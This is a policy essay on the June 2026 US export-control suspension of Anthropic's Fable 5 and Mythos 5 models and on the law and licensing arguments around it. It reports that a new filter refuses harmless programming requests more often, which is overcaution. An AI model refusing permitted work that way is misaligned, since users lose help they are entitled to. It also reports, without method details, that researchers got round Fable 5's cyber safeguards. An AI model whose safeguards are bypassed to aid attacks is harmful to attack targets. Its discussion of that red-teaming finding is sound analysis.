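On 9 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

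Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

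The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreigners. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

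Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

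### Weights, answers or access

If the models never left the country, it is unclear what Anthropic exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota considers whether the export was the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model. Each possibility would justify a different restriction.

The weights are clearly technology, and export law could cover them, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would affect only the foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff who work with them directly, and the company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

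A model's answers do cross borders, and some might themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. This theory comes closest to the actual danger, but it would justify requiring a licence only for particular answers, and a company could comply by filtering those out. Lutnick instead restricted whole models, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify any controlled item they would help to develop.

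A restriction as broad as Lutnick's therefore needs the theory that access is an export. The government's supporters can cite Loveless, who argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, from experience as an export lawyer, that controls have always reached intangible technology and software, and that a powerful AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Officials who fear a dangerous release can stop it first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Commerce could also argue that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

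The case against this reading rests mostly on earlier BIS statements. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on BIS's website. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user types a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights, design or code.

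Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing a chat with a model to the release of object code. Computers produce object code from the source code that programmers write, and people can hardly read it. The rules on deemed exports cover source code but not object code, although a patient engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distilling a model should not make a chat with it one. The comparison is fair, but it helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion of object code concerns deemed exports.

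In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power, although a court might give little weight to a bill that has not become law.

Harvard Law Review raises a further defence for Anthropic, an exception for software that its maker has already distributed widely. This defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that using Fable 5 does not give anyone the software. If that argument is right, offering Fable 5 to the public has not distributed the software either.

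Under the published rules, the stronger argument is that using a hosted service is not a transfer. The government is right that export law covers intangible knowledge, as the example of the engineer in Ohio shows, but that engineer has learned something controlled and most people who use a chatbot have not. This is a case of conversion because Commerce gave the regulations a new meaning without changing their text.

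The other ground in Lutnick's letter was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The order was broader and covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but calls using the regulation this broadly unprecedented. Legion, a legal technology company and customer, sued on 23 June, partly because its staff in Canada, a country the regulation was not written to guard against, had lost access to Fable 5.

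### Licensing conversations

Even if Commerce had the authority, export licences would be poorly suited to a public chatbot. A chip company that wants to sell 10,000 processors can tell BIS who the buyer is, where the machines will go and what they are for. Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It knew most of them only as accounts and could not say in advance what each would ask.

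A check on nationality would not have solved the problem. Suppose that 100 million foreigners try to use a model and that the check stops 99% of them:

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000

A million people would still get through, and each could count as an unlicensed export. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship. One lasting effect of the letter may therefore be that users have to give the company more personal information.

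Nationality was also the wrong test of danger. An American criminal could have used the method Amazon's researchers found as easily as a foreign criminal could, but export law cannot be used to keep a product from Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. If Anthropic had been able to comply exactly, the safeguards would have stayed the same for every user in the United States.

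The authorisation of 26 June fitted export law better, because a licensing officer can assess a list of about a hundred named institutions. Such a list works for a specialised security tool but not for an assistant that anybody can sign up for. Officials had also worried that one of Anthropic's existing partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China, which is the kind of concern that export controls ordinarily deal with.

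Reddie observes that models with public weights have avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain a model once its weights are published. The restrictions therefore fall most heavily on developers that keep their weights private, who can add safeguards and block abusive users.

### Two accounts of the risk

The government's case rests on how capable these models are. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a way around them could give strangers some of those abilities. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, a partner that both sides trusted had found one, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks says Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.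 In this view, restricting the model would do less harm than an attack on a hospital or a power grid, because the government could restore the model later.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes both the danger and the process, describing the weakness as narrow and saying that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Before launch, the company and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a general way through. Anthropic argued that if one narrow weakness were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

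After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could reproduce the most serious result. If that is correct, the order withdrew an American product without removing anyone's access to the disputed ability. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. In its first statement, Anthropic also mentioned only that the method had revealed minor, known flaws. It later disclosed that in one case the model had shown how to exploit one.

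The pressure did lead Anthropic to train a new filter by the end of June. It blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the quick result as a success. According to Anthropic, however, researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". That makes it less clear why Commerce had to act within hours.

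Some observers suspected that the export order had a different motive, Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. The department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after that dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order. Commerce could have weakened the suspicion by explaining what Fable 5 had done that its competitors had not.

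### What outsiders can check

Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which tests the decision relied on and who had run them, whether other models had the same ability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before they were imposed. These are good questions about any regulator's competence, and few of them can be answered from the public record.

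Commerce has published no criteria for when a model is too dangerous to export. Lutnick's announcement of 30 June referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that an item reaches someone the seller did not intend it for. Other developers cannot tell from the announcement which weaknesses would prompt a letter from the department, or which fixes would satisfy it.

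Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, a government body that does technical evaluations (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other departments had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing an ordinary export licence, so the letter faced fewer internal checks than a single sale of chips might.

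Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had done no preparation and hired no experts, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. That is too harsh on CAISI, the Commerce body that evaluates advanced models, which by Anthropic's account built on nearly two years of joint testing. Khan's point about opacity is stronger. Two days before the letter, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Outsiders lost one of the few ways to judge its work.

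A company that disagreed had little recourse. Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, and it chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer advises other companies that cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. That is probably sound advice, but when companies follow it, courts seldom get to decide whether the government's reading of the law is right. Legion's lawsuit raised that question, though the withdrawal of the controls may have left little for a judge to rule on.

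*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that the executive order's classified test could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and so provide a foundation for a workable system of review. Such a test would be better than a decision based on one company's report about another's product. There is a reason to keep it secret, since publishing it might teach attackers what to look for. But the order covers only cyberattacks, and if the government publishes neither the questions nor the scores, nobody else can find its mistakes.

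### Licensing without a licence

On 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial reprieve, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI objected to making government control over early access permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early July the administration cleared a broad launch.

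OpenAI received no export order, so the request was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best products overnight. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the request showed Anthropic was not a special case. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

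The core argument that the United States now has de facto licensing is that the executive order's review is voluntary, but the letter showed what can happen to a company that displeases the government, so a sensible company asks for permission. Critics on the right and left agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would amount to involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that together they did.

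The order's promise not to create licensing offers companies little protection against this, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Commerce acted under a separate export statute. Just Security argued in another article that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Here, two weeks of negotiation ended in a settlement before courts had time to act.

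The word "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more predictable than it is. A learner driver knows what the test involves and can retake it after failing, whereas an AI developer does not know the standard, cannot be sure who will decide, and can lose permission after release. The word also exaggerates the system's reach, since the known interventions in June involved two companies with the most capable models.

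The framework meant to make the process regular has not cleared this up. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them. By September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were mostly large, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that plans to publish its weights has the most to lose from an unknown standard, because it cannot withdraw the model after release.

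A freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project produced 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November, the White House's cyber office declined to hand over the key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

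The critics mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that it supported such a power if a statute made the process transparent, fair and technically grounded. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and judicial review. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Unlike export law, a statute could apply to both Americans and foreigners. It could also require a company to fix a safeguard without making it check anyone's nationality.

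### A published rule for rented chips

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the question of remote use, this time for chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced processors may rent time on them in another country's data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

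The rule deals with the same problem as the June letter, a capability that crosses borders while the technology stays where it is. But BIS required a licence for the chip, which does cross a border, so it did not have to claim that renting a computer is an export. It also put the duty to check customers on data centres that sell large amounts of computing power, which are much better placed to know their customers than a chatbot provider with millions of accounts. Companies can read the text and had 60 days to comment, although the rule took effect before the comment period ended.

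The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not deserve all the credit for the better design. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the only published American export rule on model weights.
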